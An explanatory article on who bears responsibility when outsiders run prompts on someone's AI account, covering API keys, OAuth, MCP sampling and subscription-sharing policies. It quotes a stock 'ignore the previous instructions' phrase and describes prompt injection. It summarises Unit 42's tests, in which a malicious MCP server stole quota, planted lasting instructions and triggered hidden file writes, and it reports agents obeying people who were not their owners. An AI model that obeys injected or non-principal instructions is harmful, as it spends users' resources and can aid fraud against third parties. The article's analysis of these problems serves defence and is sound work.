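# Who is responsible when third parties use someone else's AI model

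## How someone else can come to use your AI model

Third-party use of an AI model happens when a model runs on one person's account in response to text that someone else supplied. The text may come from a company whose app the account holder installed, the writer of a web page, or a thief. The provider still charges the account, applies its rules to it, and records the use under it. If the output harms someone, it may be traced to an account holder who never saw the request.

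Most people who use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, reach it over the internet through a provider that hosts it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They send some text, called the prompt, and the model generates a reply. Each such exchange is a call. Some people run openly published models on their own hardware instead, so they have no provider account that a stranger could use.

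### Accounts, keys, tokens and quotas

An account ties calls to a customer and holds a name or email address, usually a means of payment, and a history of use. OpenAI tells its users that an account is for the individual who created it and that anyone else should open their own. The account holder is the person or organisation whose account, key or plan the provider charges for a generation, regardless of who wrote the prompt.

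People usually log in to an account with a password, while programs use other credentials, such as API keys. An API (application programming interface) is the channel through which software calls the model, and an API key is a secret string that the software sends with each call. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* defines it as a unique code that identifies the customer's requests. The provider checks the key and charges its owner, but can't tell from the key who sent it. A copy therefore works as well as the original until the owner revokes the key, unless the owner has taken a further precaution, such as telling the provider to accept calls only from listed network addresses.

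An OAuth token gives narrower access. OAuth is a widely used standard for delegated access, which lets an app or agent use an account on another service within set limits. The app sends the user to the provider's sign-in page, where the user sees the permissions the app has requested and approves or refuses them. If the user approves, the provider issues a token, which the app presents with later requests. The user never gives the app a password and can withdraw the token without changing one. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an AI assistant read a Google Calendar but not alter it.

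A person can also delegate access to the model itself. According to Docker's *ChatGPT (OpenAI account)*, users of the Docker Agent software can sign in with a ChatGPT account instead of supplying an API key, and the usage then counts against their ChatGPT plan.

A quota is the amount of model use that an account holder has paid for or that the provider has allotted. According to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, from December 2026 customers on the Plus, Pro and Business plans have a single allowance that covers both ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI measures the allowance in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes (unrelated to OAuth tokens). Harder tasks and more advanced models generally use more of them. A customer who runs out can wait for the allowance to reset, upgrade the plan or buy credits. Some API customers instead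 keep a balance of credits, and Anthropic lets them have their card charged automatically whenever the balance falls to a threshold. A stranger's calls may therefore cost the account holder money, or may only use up service already paid for.

### What the provider records

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for tracing harmful AI activity to an account. The method assumes that the provider logs the input, output, time, session and account of each call and keeps the log for a limited time.

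In practice, a provider's records can be patchy. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of calls through its API for up to 30 days by default, and longer where the law requires it or where it needs them to protect its services or other people. These logs may contain prompts and responses, along with the labels that OpenAI's automated classifiers attach to them. Under the arrangement in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), however, the company keeps neither the prompts nor the responses of eligible API customers once it has processed a request, with exceptions that include any image a scan flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Customers who take up the arrangement also become responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's policies.

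A complete log shows which account made a call, but it may not show who wanted the call made.

### Account holder and requesting party

The requesting party is whoever supplies the prompt or content that causes the model to generate output. When someone types a question into a chatbot, they are both the account holder and the requesting party. When a shop uses the same model in a help window on its website, the shop holds the account but a customer supplies the prompt, so the provider may know only the shop. Although OpenAI does not require it, its *Safety best practices* recommends that such businesses attach a "safety identifier" to each call, typically a scrambled form of the customer's username or email address, so that they can trace misuse to an individual.

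The shop chose to let the public use the model, and it wrote the software that passes their questions along. Responsibility is harder to assign when a private person holds the account and a company or a stranger supplies the prompt. There may also be an injured person, who suffers a loss because of what the model wrote or did and who may never have dealt with the account holder, the requesting party or the provider.

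Other people's use of your model can do more harm when the model runs as an agent. An agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out actions with tools, such as sending mail or running code, rather than only writing replies. Shapira and colleagues gave agents email accounts, chat access and control of their own virtual computers, and had twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks, often trying to break them. In some of the eleven cases the team wrote up, agents obeyed people who were not their owners. The researchers were looking for failures and picked out representative ones, so the study shows that this happens but not how often.

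Shapira and colleagues define the "owner" as the person who sets up the agent and can change its permissions, while Chocron and colleagues define the "operator" as whoever builds the agent, controls its prompts and holds the account. Both definitions suit someone who runs their own agent, but they fit badly when a person lends a paid plan to another company's app, because then one party holds the account and another controls the prompts.

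### Four routes

An outsider can come to use someone else's model in four main ways.

- The account holder gives permission in advance. A user approves an app once, and the app can then draw on the user's paid plan up to a limit, an arrangement that OpenAI calls subscription sharing.
- A server makes a request during use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications, called clients, to outside tools and data, called servers; under its "sampling" feature, which Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) marks as deprecated but still part of the standard, a server can ask the user's client to run a generation on the server's behalf.
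- Someone hides instructions in content. This is prompt injection: text placed in a web page, email or document so that a model reading it follows it as an instruction, in the manner of "ignore the previous instructions and do this instead".
- Someone steals or resells credentials. A person who finds an API key in published code, for example, can spend the owner's quota without the owner's consent, or sell the key to others who will.

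Prompt injection works because a model receives its user's request and the material it is given as a single text, and cannot reliably tell instructions it should follow from text it should only read. Chocron and colleagues describe a browsing agent that encounters an injected instruction on a web page and begins copying out private data, which its owner never asked it to do. Outsiders do not always need to hide their instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, agents wrongly obeyed people who could write to them directly by chat or email.

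The routes differ most in what the account holder agreed to. A user who connects an app has agreed to some use of the model, though perhaps not to the particular prompt the app later sends, while the owner of a stolen key has not agreed to any. Routes can also combine, as when an app with proper permission reads a document that contains an injected instruction, or an agent passes its task to a second agent on a different account. A delegation chain is the sequence of users, agents and services that a request passes through before the final action. The longer the chain, the further the account holder may be from the person who made the request.

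### Four questions

People who ask who is responsible are usually asking four questions at once, which different institutions answer using different evidence.

The provider charges the account that the credential belongs to, even if someone else used it. The account holder may later get a refund or bring a claim against whoever ran up the bill, but neither is certain.

It is for the provider and its customers to settle who breached the provider's rules. A provider can restrict or close an account, which may affect people who did nothing wrong. OpenAI says one reason to use safety identifiers is that they reduce the chance that one user's misuse will disrupt access for the whole organisation.

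Who owes damages is a legal question. The injured person often has no contract with anyone involved, and a court may want to know what each party did, knew or should have prevented, which a bill doesn't show.

Attribution means using evidence to establish which account, and which requesting party, caused a given output or action. An investigator may identify the account but not the party behind the request. Accountability means having to answer for an outcome, whether by losing access, paying damages or explaining what happened. A person can be easy to identify without being accountable.

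Suppose a thief uses a stolen API key to write scam emails. The provider bills the key's owner and logs the use under the owner's account. The thief broke the rules but may be impossible to identify. Whether the owner owes the victims anything, perhaps for leaving the key in public view, is a legal question that can't be answered from the bill or the log.

### Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana pays for a monthly AI plan and connects a note-taking app to it, so that the app can summarise her notes without a second subscription. She follows the steps in OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT*. First she signs in, which gives the app's maker her name, email address and profile picture. Then, separately, she allows the app to use her plan and sets a limit on how much it may use. According to OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)*, this sharing is off until the user turns it on,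 and it can include credits she has bought as well as her monthly allowance. It does not give the app access to her past conversations.

One afternoon the app's server sends a prompt for a polite email in which a building firm tells a customer that it has changed banks. The request has nothing to do with notes. The model, running on Ana's plan, writes the email. Somebody sends it to Ben, who has never heard of Ana or the app. Ben owes a builder $4,000 and pays it into the new account, but the builder never receives the money.

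Two details that will matter later are still open. The app's maker may be dishonest, or it may be an honest company whose server an intruder has taken over. The server may call the provider directly under Ana's permission, or ask a program on Ana's laptop to run the prompt, as in sampling.

Ana can see that she connected the app, what limit she set and how much of her allowance is left. A short email uses very little of the allowance, so that figure gives her almost no warning. If the server calls the provider directly, she presumably does not see the prompt. If the request passes through her laptop, the program there may show her the prompt first. Model Context Protocol recommends this but does not require it. In either case, she cannot see where the email went.

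The app's maker can see what its server sent and what came back if it keeps records and checks them. An honest company may not know that an intruder is on its server. If the intruder copied the text and sent it from elsewhere, Ben will not appear in the company's records.

The provider can see the prompt, the reply, the time and Ana's account. It may also have the app's identifier and the permissions she approved from the sign-in, but a record that Ana authorised an app does not by itself prove that the app made a particular call. The provider cannot see whether the email is sent or the payment arrives. The prompt may not look criminal either, since firms do change banks and write to their customers about it.

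Ben has the email, the address it came from and the details of the bank account that received his money. None of these identifies a model, a provider or Ana, and he may not suspect that a machine wrote the message. Someone would have to connect his evidence with the provider's, and there may be little time to do it. If Ana's provider deletes its logs after 30 days, and Ben learns of the fraud when the builder chases the unpaid bill six weeks later, the prompt will already have been deleted.

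## Model Context Protocol sampling: servers that ask the user's model to write

In most uses of the Model Context Protocol, the user's AI application requests something from an outside server, such as the contents of a file. With sampling, the server instead supplies a prompt for the user's model. The server's operator is then the requesting party, but the user is still the account holder and pays. Few applications support sampling, and the project that maintains the protocol began to retire the feature in July 2026.

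### Hosts, clients and servers

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat program or a code editor. It runs one client for each server, and each client exchanges messages only with its own server. A server is an outside program that offers tools (functions the model can call), resources (data it can read) and ready-made prompts. It may run on the user's computer or on a company's machines elsewhere. The host keeps the full conversation, controls what each server can see and handles the user's permissions. Because the host and its clients form a single program, people usually call the whole program the client.

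A server that summarises documents needs a language model. Its operator could open an account with a provider and pay for each summary. With sampling, the server can instead use the model its user already has. VS Code (2025), the team behind Microsoft's code editor, presented this to users as a convenience because servers could use "your existing model subscription" and would not have to manage their own API keys. The user picks which models a server may use.

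### A request, step by step

The project names each revision of the protocol by its date. Under the current one, 2026-07-28, a sampling request goes as follows.

1. The user asks for something, and the client calls a tool on the server. In that call the client declares that it supports sampling. Without the declaration, the server may not ask for it.
2. The server replies that it needs more input before it can finish. The reply contains a `sampling/createMessage` request, which holds the prompt the server wants the model to answer.
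3. The client may show the request to the user, who can approve, edit or refuse it.
4. The client picks a model and sends it the prompt. If a provider hosts the model, the provider charges the user's account.
5. The client may show the user the model's reply before the server gets it.
6. The client repeats the original tool call with the reply attached, and the server completes the task.

If the user refuses, the client can simply stop, since the server is not waiting for an answer.

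A note-taking server might send this request:

```json
{
  "method": "sampling/createMessage",
  "params": {
    "maxTokens": 200,
    "systemPrompt": "Write plainly and keep all dates.",
    "modelPreferences": {
      "costPriority": 0.8,
      "hints": [{ "name": "claude" }]
    },
    "messages": [{
      "role": "user",
      "content": { "type": "text", "text": "Shorten these notes: ..." }
    }]
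  }
}
```

| Field | What the server supplies | What the client may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| `messages` | The prompt itself | Let the user read and change it |
| `systemPrompt` | Background instructions for the model | Change or ignore them without telling the server |
| `modelPreferences` | Suggested model names, and weights from 0 to 1 for low cost, speed and capability | Choose another model, even from a different provider |
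| `maxTokens` | The greatest length of the reply | Nothing: the client must respect the limit |

The label `user` on the message is misleading, because the server wrote the text. The only other role for sampling messages is `assistant`, which is for the model's replies. The sampling rules also don't require the client to tell the provider which server a prompt came from. If the client forwards the message unchanged, it will look in the provider's log as if the account holder wrote it.

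The length limit only partly protects the account holder from a large bill. It applies to each reply separately and doesn't cover the prompt, which also costs money. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, a server may respond to the repeated tool call with another request for input, so a single call can lead to many generations. The specification recommends that clients limit the rate of sampling requests but doesn't specify a maximum rate.

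### What the specification asks of clients

The Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a sampling request. Applications should also make requests easy to review, let users view and edit the prompt before it goes to the model, and show users the reply before it goes to the server.

The specification uses "SHOULD" for all of this. As in many internet standards, "MUST" in capitals marks an absolute requirement, while "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that a developer may depart from for a good reason, after weighing the consequences. A client can therefore comply with the protocol even if it runs every request without showing it to anyone, but it must respect the server's length limit.

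Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), the overview for the previous revision, states that "Users must explicitly approve any LLM sampling requests." This wording looks stricter, but its "must" is in lower case, and the overview gives the fixed meanings only to capitalised words. The overview also states that the protocol cannot enforce the principle. A later version of the overview omits both the line and sampling itself.

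In 2026, the project turned one recommendation into a requirement. Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with a Client request* (2026) allows a server to ask for a generation only while it is handling a request from the client. This rules out, for example, a background program that runs every minute and uses the user's model. The working group behind the change searched GitHub for projects that made requests the rule forbids and found one, which belonged to the proposal's author.

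The rule helps with attribution because each generation now follows from a call that the client made and could have logged. But it limits only when a server can make a request, not what it can request. The original call may also have come from an agent acting for the user, with no person watching.

### When the client approves automatically

Automatic approval changes who decides about the prompt, but not who pays. It is fair to ask a user who read and approved a prompt to explain that choice. With automatic approval, the account holder's last decision may have been to connect the server weeks earlier. The server's operator chose the prompt's contents, and the client's developer chose to leave out a check that the specification recommends, so both had more control over the output than the account holder did. The account holder is more responsible if they turned the check off themselves, knowing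 what it was for.

A developer can end up with automatic approval without much thought. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, once a developer registers a function to handle sampling requests, the official Ruby library fulfills them and repeats the original call automatically. The user sees a review screen only if the developer adds one.

The client also probably has the best evidence, since it can identify which server sent the prompt and which account ran it. The server does not have to store its own request, because it can put whatever it needs into a string that the client must return without inspecting. The sampling rules do not require the client to keep a log either. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) recommends that clients and servers identify themselves in each message, but these names are self-reported, so a malicious server could supply a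 false one.

Suppose Ana's note-taking app works through sampling. She asks the AI program on her laptop to summarise a page of notes, and the program calls the app's server, which an intruder controls. The server sends back a prompt to write the email about the builder's new bank account. If the program shows Ana the prompt, she can see that it has nothing to do with her notes and refuse. If the program approves requests automatically, her model writes the email, the intruder collects it, and she may still receive her summary. The provider's log shows Ana's account and a prompt labelled as the user's. The program's log, if it kept one, links that prompt to the app's server. The app's maker may also have a record, unless the intruder erased it. Ana might have to explain the prompt to her provider, although she never saw it, the intruder wrote it, and the program's developer removed her chance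 to refuse it.

### Tools inside sampling

At first, servers could use sampling only to request a reply from the model. The 2025-11-25 revision also let them give the model tools. Chafik (2025), in *Sampling With Tools*, proposed the change so that servers could run their own agents "using the client's tokens", with the user still supervising.

The server sends a prompt and a list of tools. The model may return a tool call, such as a weather lookup for Paris, instead of an answer. The client passes the call to the server, which runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all in a new sampling request. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the server stops. A client has to declare support for tools separately, and the specification recommends that both sides limit the number of rounds.

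The account holder pays for the agent's decisions, and the server carries them out. Each round resends the earlier messages, so later rounds tend to cost more. The server can offer the model tools that it has not listed for the client. The model's tool requests are visible to the client, but the server's report is the client's only source for what happened next. If such an agent sent harmful emails, the decision to send them would have come from the account holder's model, and the server would have sent them.

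Approval also becomes more tedious. In the specification's example, the user goes through four reviews for a question about the weather in two cities. People who face that many for a simple question may well start approving without reading, and their approval is then weak evidence of what they knew.

Chafik left out a broader version in which the client could run other servers' tools during the loop. One risk was that a user who allowed a Gmail tool by mistake would give the requesting server access to private email.

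### Unit 42's tests

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested what a malicious server could do with sampling. The team added a tool to a demonstration server published by Anthropic. The tool summarised code as advertised, but also slipped extra instructions into the prompts it sent. The team connected the server to a widely used coding assistant, which it did not name, and asked the assistant to summarise a file. The test assumed that the assistant and the model were working properly and that the user had already connected the server.

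In the first test, of quota theft, the server requested a piece of fiction along with the summary. The model wrote about 1,000 extra words, which counted against the user's quota, but the user saw only the summary because the assistant condensed the server's output before displaying it. The story appeared only in the raw logs, which few users would open. Unit 42 notes that other clients may display the full reply or warn the user.

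In the second test, the server had the model include an instruction in its reply, and the reply became part of the text the assistant used to answer later questions. The assistant then answered the user's next question in the style of a pirate. This was harmless, but a less visible instruction could have distorted the assistant's advice for the rest of the session.

The third test was hidden tool use. The server's prompt led the model to call a tool that wrote an unrequested file to the user's computer. The assistant mentioned the file in the middle of the summary, where a reader could easily miss it. The malicious server had supplied the file-writing tool, but the same attack could have used a tool from another server on the same machine, one the user had installed for legitimate reasons.

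All three are forms of prompt injection, but unlike text on a public web page, the server's text arrived through a connection the user had set up. The tests show that the attacks can work on one product. Unit 42 reports no success rates and did not compare clients, so the results don't show how common the weakness is. They do show that an account holder may notice very little. In the first test, the user asked for a summary and got one, and nothing on the screen suggested that the account had been charged for anything else.

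The team recommends several defences:

- Clients should keep the user's content separate from text the server adds, and scan requests for hidden or suspicious instructions.
- They should set token limits to suit the task, cap how often a server can ask, and flag unusual usage.
- They should remove instruction-like text from replies and ask the user before any tool runs.
- They should keep servers away from the conversation history.

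These are sensible measures, but the team gives no test results for them, and its employer sells products in this area. The client's developer would have to implement nearly all of them. A user can refuse to connect a server, and can read the prompts if the client displays them, but cannot add a filter to someone else's software. This is a reason to expect more of the developer than of the user when a client has none of these protections.

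### Why the project is retiring sampling

The 2026-07-28 revision of the Model Context Protocol deprecates sampling, so it stays in the specification for now, but developers should not add it to new software. Specification Enhancement Proposal 2577 (SEP-2577), which proposed the change, gives three main reasons. Sampling is hard to build properly because a client needs human approval, model selection, security measures and, since 2025, support for tool loops. Few clients had adopted it since its introduction in November 2024. A server that needs a model can also call a provider directly.

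The proposal also cites security as a benefit of retiring sampling. It calls sampling the most security-sensitive of the three features it retires, because servers can use it for prompt injection and to extract data. The proposal thus treats human approval as part of the burden of supporting sampling, which may help explain why the specification never made approval compulsory.

*MCP Clients*, a survey by the unofficial site modelcontextprotocol.info, checked the documentation of five clients in October 2026 and found that only VS Code's mentioned sampling. A client may support a feature that its documentation omits, but the site also connected Anthropic's Claude Code to a test server and found that Claude Code did not declare sampling. Some smaller products do offer sampling, including the desktop chat program AIQL TUUI and the coding tool Amp, according to Model Context Protocol's *Example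 Clients*, a community-maintained list.

Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) lists the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027 as the earliest that could remove sampling. Under Model Context Protocol's policy on retiring features, the core maintainers decide when to remove a deprecated feature and may leave it in place for much longer. They need no further proposal to remove it, although Model Context Protocol (2026) had announced in May that they would. If attackers were actively exploiting a flaw that had no other fix, the maintainers could shorten the twelve-month wait to as few as ninety days. Software that still uses an older revision would keep sampling even after newer revisions remove it.

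### What still works

The official documents seem inconsistent about what happens during the deprecation period. SEP-2577 states that the messages passing between client and server will not change during this time. But Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, part of the manual for the official Python library, states that a server gets an error if it sends a sampling request in the old way on a 2026-07-28 session.

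The same revision made two separate changes. SEP-2577 deprecated sampling and, as promised, did not change how it works. Another proposal, SEP-2322, changed how servers send all such requests. Until then, a server could send `sampling/createMessage` to the client over an open connection while a tool call was in progress. The new revision removes that channel, and Model Context Protocol requires servers to put the request inside their reply to the client's call instead, as in the steps above. It describes this as a breaking change, so the Python manual is right on this point.

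Sampling still works on new sessions if the server uses the new method. The old method works only when the client and server have agreed on the 2025-11-25 revision or an earlier one. The Python library passes both kinds of request to the same client function, so an approval screen built for the old method can also work for the new one.

One aim of SEP-2322 was to make features like sampling easier to adopt. The Model Context Protocol project had found that use of these features was very low or blocked among many remote servers, partly because servers had to hold connections open. In the same revision, the project removed that obstacle and told developers to stop adding sampling.

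### Servers that pay for their own model

The project advises developers to have their servers call a provider directly. The server's operator then holds the account and writes the prompts, so a provider that detects abuse can act against the operator instead of a customer who happened to be connected. The operator also pays for the prompts, which gives it a reason to watch its usage for problems such as runaway loops.

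With sampling, the client chooses the model and can let the user read or refuse the prompt. If the server calls a provider itself instead, the user loses some control because the prompt never passes through the client. The user may not know which company received their data, or that a model was involved.

Even when a server uses its own key, the party paying for a request isn't always the party making it. A server that passes along its users' text is in the same position as the shop with a help window. A person who installs a server on their own computer may also give it their own API key, so they still pay but no longer have an approval screen. An operator that would rather not pay can ask users to share a paid plan, and those users then pay without getting the chance to see each prompt.

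## Lending a ChatGPT or Claude subscription to another app

OpenAI lets subscribers use their ChatGPT plan inside certain other companies' apps. Anthropic forbids other companies from running their apps on a customer's Claude plan, although it makes an exception for its own coding program, Claude Code. In both cases, the subscriber wants to use a plan they already pay for in a tool they like, and the tool's maker would rather not pay for the model use. The policies also affect what the provider can later find out about who requested a piece of text.

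### Permission to sign in and permission to spend

Sign in with ChatGPT lets people log in to another app, such as the document tool Notion, with their ChatGPT account instead of creating another password. The login alone does not give Notion the right to run a model. OpenAI offers the login to all ChatGPT users, including members of organisations unless an administrator blocks it. OpenAI lists Airtable, GitLab, HubSpot, Notion, Supabase and Vercel as the initial partners.

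An app must ask for permission to use a subscriber's plan separately from sign-in, and the user can refuse and still sign in. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), eligible Plus and Pro subscribers choose which apps may use their allowance and set a limit for each one. The app doesn't need an API key, and its usage counts against the subscriber's existing allowance. Its maker may still charge for the app itself.

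An app needs further approval to access data. For example, HubSpot, which makes marketing software, can ask for access to a user's ChatGPT advertising account. An organisation's administrator can approve such access for its members, but each member still has to authorise it.

The limit restricts how much an app uses but not what it asks the model to write, so it can cap the subscriber's loss without protecting anyone who receives the output.

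OpenAI still forbids subscribers to share their credentials or resell access, even when they have permission to share their allowance (*What is ChatGPT Plus?*). Its account-sharing policy explains that a shared login can expose personal and payment data, and that misuse is more likely when several people use one account. An app with its own permission avoids the risk of exposing data through a shared login because it never holds the password. It does little to reduce the risk of misuse, because someone else's prompts still run on the subscriber's account.

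### What an app can cost the subscriber

An app that uses a lot of a subscription's allowance leaves less for the subscriber. This matters more now that ChatGPT and Codex share one allowance. TrustList's *OpenAI puts ChatGPT and Codex on one shared allowance from December* notes that "Instant" chat, ChatGPT's quick-reply mode, doesn't count toward the shared allowance. A subscriber whose apps had used up the allowance could therefore still use Instant chat.

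OpenAI's own products use a subscriber's credits once the allowance runs out, but partner apps can't spend them unless the subscriber turns on a separate setting. Without that permission, a faulty app can waste the part of the allowance it has access to, but it can't spend money the subscriber has set aside for extra use.

With permission, the app might also trigger new purchases. Some subscribers can turn on automatic reload, which buys enough credits to reach a chosen target whenever the balance falls below a chosen minimum. In an example from OpenAI, a subscriber with 40 credits, a minimum of 100 and a target of 500 would buy 460 at once. If a partner app spends from the same balance, it could presumably trigger a reload. The subscriber can cap the monthly total of these purchases.

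OpenAI reviews claims for used credits only if there was a billing error or it confirms unauthorised use. This rule suits a subscriber whose password was stolen better than it suits Ana. She authorised the app, and it stayed within the limit she set, but she did not authorise the prompt about the builder's bank account. OpenAI would have to decide whether use within an approved limit can be unauthorised.

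### The launch and the number of partners

OpenAI announced subscription sharing for more apps at its DevDay developer conference on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) presents the day's releases as part of a commitment to "an open ecosystem".

The best estimate is that 16 companies took part on launch day, though reports differ. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, counted about 15 launch partners, and *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives 16. Some reports put the number above 60. OpenAI's release notes give no total but describe a limited preview, which fits the lower figures better. The lists are easy to mix up because OpenAI had six named partners for the login and, according to 凤凰网, 32 companies in a separate marketplace where businesses buy software.

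The ecosystem is also not fully open, because a developer who wants to add Sign in with ChatGPT has to fill in a form and wait for OpenAI to respond.

OpenAI's written rules had been stricter a few months earlier. A copy of its *What is ChatGPT Pro* page from 31 May 2026 prohibited "using ChatGPT to power third-party services". The current version lists credential sharing, resale and automatic data extraction as the prohibited uses. The older wording would have been hard to reconcile with a feature that lets a third party's service run on a subscriber's plan.

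### How a tool borrows another program's login

Subscribers were already using ChatGPT plans in outside tools before DevDay, sometimes with OpenAI's help. Zed, which makes a code editor, announced in spring 2026 that it had worked with OpenAI to accept ChatGPT plans. People also used their plans to sign in to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through chat apps.

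Some of these tools used a login that OpenAI built for its own coding program, Codex. Docker calls this login "Sign in with ChatGPT", which is also the name of the newer arrangement for partners.

In OAuth, each registered app has a client ID, a name that it presents when it asks a user to sign in. A company can prove that an ID is its own with a secret kept on its server, but a program installed on people's computers can't keep a secret, because anyone can take the program apart and read the secret. Another program can therefore present the same client ID.

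Documentation on pkg.go.dev (2026), a directory of software written in the Go language, describes a package that does this with Codex's ID.

1. The tool opens OpenAI's sign-in page and presents Codex's client ID, along with a scrambled version of a random string it has just made up.
2. The user signs in and approves.
3. OpenAI sends the browser back to an address on the user's own computer, with a short-lived code attached.
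4. The tool exchanges the code for tokens, and supplies the original random string to show that it is the program that started the login.
5. The tool calls the model with one token and uses another to renew it when it is about to expire.

The random string stops another program from stealing the code partway through the login, but it doesn't prove that the program that started the login is Codex. OpenAI knows that Ana signed in and that the software gave Codex's ID, but it can't tell from the login alone that she was using something else. It might work that out from the wording of the prompts, their timing or an optional name the tool adds.

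When a login is borrowed rather than stolen, the subscriber knows about it and wants it. The provider may tolerate it too, as OpenAI did with OpenClaw. But the record lists the wrong program even when everyone is behaving honestly, which makes attribution difficult.

### Anthropic's restrictions

Anthropic tried to stop the same practice in January 2026, when it began blocking outside tools that posed as Claude Code to use Claude subscriptions. Its abuse filters had already banned some of the tools' users. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, said publicly that the tools created unusual traffic and left out the usage data that Claude Code sends, so staff had trouble helping customers who asked about limits or bans.

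In February, Anthropic stated explicitly in its documentation that subscription logins were for its own products. On 4 April, it stopped letting subscribers use their plan's normal limits in OpenClaw. They could still connect OpenClaw to Claude if they paid for that use separately, either on top of their subscription or through an API key.

Zed reported that Anthropic would change its billing again from 15 June, charging for use of its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, through credits separate from the normal subscription limits. *This will get you banned from your ChatGPT subscription*, a blog post by the software company Manifest, said Anthropic was limiting subscriptions to use in its own apps and described OpenAI as fairly relaxed by comparison.

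As of November 2026, Anthropic tells developers who build products on Claude to use API keys. They may not offer a Claude login inside their own apps, send requests through a customer's Free, Pro, Max or Ultra plan, or collect the customer's login tokens. Anthropic may enforce these rules without notice.

A company may nevertheless run Claude Code on its platform and let customers sign in with their own Claude plans. It must accept Anthropic's commercial terms, leave the program unmodified and keep all of its built-in login methods. Each customer signs in personally, and Anthropic bills them directly. The company may not pay for customers' use or resell it.

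Suppose a company rents out computers for programming. It can preinstall Claude Code and let customers log in with their own Max plans. But if the company's own coding agent sends requests through a customer's Max plan, the company breaks the rule, even if the customer asked for this and the agent uses no more of the plan than Claude Code would.

Anthropic says its advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage" of both Claude Code and the Agent SDK, which suggests that subscribers may use their plans to run small agents they write for themselves. A product that serves other people needs an API key.

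Under the exception, Anthropic still knows which program is being used, but not necessarily who wrote the prompt. Keeping Claude Code unmodified guards against another tool passing itself off as Claude Code. But Claude Code can still read a file that a stranger wrote, and a hosting company can put text into the files it reads.

### Google's suspensions

Google enforced a similar restriction more abruptly. In February 2026 it suspended accounts, including some belonging to paying subscribers, that people had connected to OpenClaw through the login for Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Varun Mohan, who works on Antigravity, said a surge of this traffic had made the service worse for other users. Mohan acknowledged that some affected users had not known they were breaking the terms, and said Google would give them a way to return.

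That partial reversal was sensible. A person who follows a popular program's setup instructions and signs in on a genuine Google page has little reason to suspect a violation. The program's developer is better placed to know whose client ID it uses. But an open-source tool may have no account with the provider, which leaves only the subscriber's account to suspend.

### Why the companies chose differently

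Anthropic gave cost most clearly as its reason. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said when the April change was announced that Claude subscriptions were not designed for the way tools such as OpenClaw use the model. A monthly plan has a fixed price, and its limits can be generous because most people stay well below them. An agent that runs through the night can reach those limits every day.

Subscribers can fairly reply that if Anthropic sells a certain amount of use, it shouldn't matter which program uses it. But the price depends on how many customers reach the limit, so a provider that let agents run freely would probably have to raise the price or lower the limit for everyone. This supports charging separately for heavy automated use, but gives less support to blocking an outside tool that someone uses about as much as they would use Claude Code.

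Cherny also pointed to caching. A model has to process the whole conversation each time it replies, but a provider can store its work on the opening part and reuse it if the next request begins with exactly the same text. Anthropic had tuned Claude Code to do this, but outside tools often didn't reuse the stored work. Under OpenAI's published rates for its Word, Excel and PowerPoint tools, cached input costs a tenth as much as other input, so an agent that resends 100,000 tokens of conversation to GPT-6 Astra would use 25 credits for that text without caching and 2.5 with it.

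A developer can often fix poor caching by keeping the start of each prompt the same, and Cherny offered changes to OpenClaw's code for this purpose. Poor caching is therefore a good reason to set technical standards or charge inefficient tools more, but a weaker reason to exclude every outside tool, including those that cache well.

OpenAI and its partners have emphasised user choice. Zed said that both it and OpenAI wanted people to use agentic tools however they liked, and contrasted this with Anthropic's separate credits and GitHub's move to usage-based charges. Letting other apps use a subscription benefits subscribers who prefer another editor, and allows small developers to offer AI features without paying for every customer's requests. OpenAI also limits choice, because it decides which apps can join.

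Neither company has cited competition as a reason for its policy, but each policy fits the company's commercial interests. Anthropic's rule makes Claude Code the cheapest way to use Claude heavily for programming. OpenAI's policy attracts people who dislike that rule. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and joined OpenAI in February 2026, accused Anthropic of copying popular features and then locking out open-source tools. He knew the dispute well but had a stake in it, and the timing he pointed to does not show why Anthropic acted.

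Manifest likewise infers that OpenAI accepts the cost to draw people towards its own tools or win over communities of developers. Manifest uses hypothetical figures to ask what would happen if outside tools grew from 10% to 50% of Codex traffic. OpenAI could tighten its policy if the cost became too high, and the limits on each app would make it easier to do so gradually.

Anthropic said in January, through Shihipar, that it wanted to understand the traffic. OpenAI did not cite the ability to identify apps as a reason for subscription sharing when it announced the feature, but the design provides that ability. When someone has to explain a harmful output, being able to identify the app matters more than the price of the plan.

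### What an app's own token can prove

OpenAI's sign-in records show that a particular person connected a particular app. They may include the user's network address and device, and the app's identifier and permissions.

Subscription sharing should allow a closer link between each call and the app that made it. OpenAI must count each app's use separately to enforce a separate limit for each, so its systems presumably identify which app's permission each call uses. But the company may not store that information with the prompt, or may not keep it for long. If it keeps only a running total, an investigator could learn that an app used 3% of Ana's allowance but not which texts it requested.

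| Arrangement | Who pays for the model | What the provider can tell about the app |
|---|---|---|
| Partner app with subscription sharing | The user, through a ChatGPT plan | Which app's permission the call used |
| Outside tool with Codex's login | The user, through a ChatGPT plan | That the software gave Codex's ID, plus any clues in the traffic |
| Unmodified Claude Code on another company's platform | The user, through a Claude plan | That the program is Claude Code, and perhaps where it is running |
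| App with its own API key | The app's maker | Which customer's key the call used |

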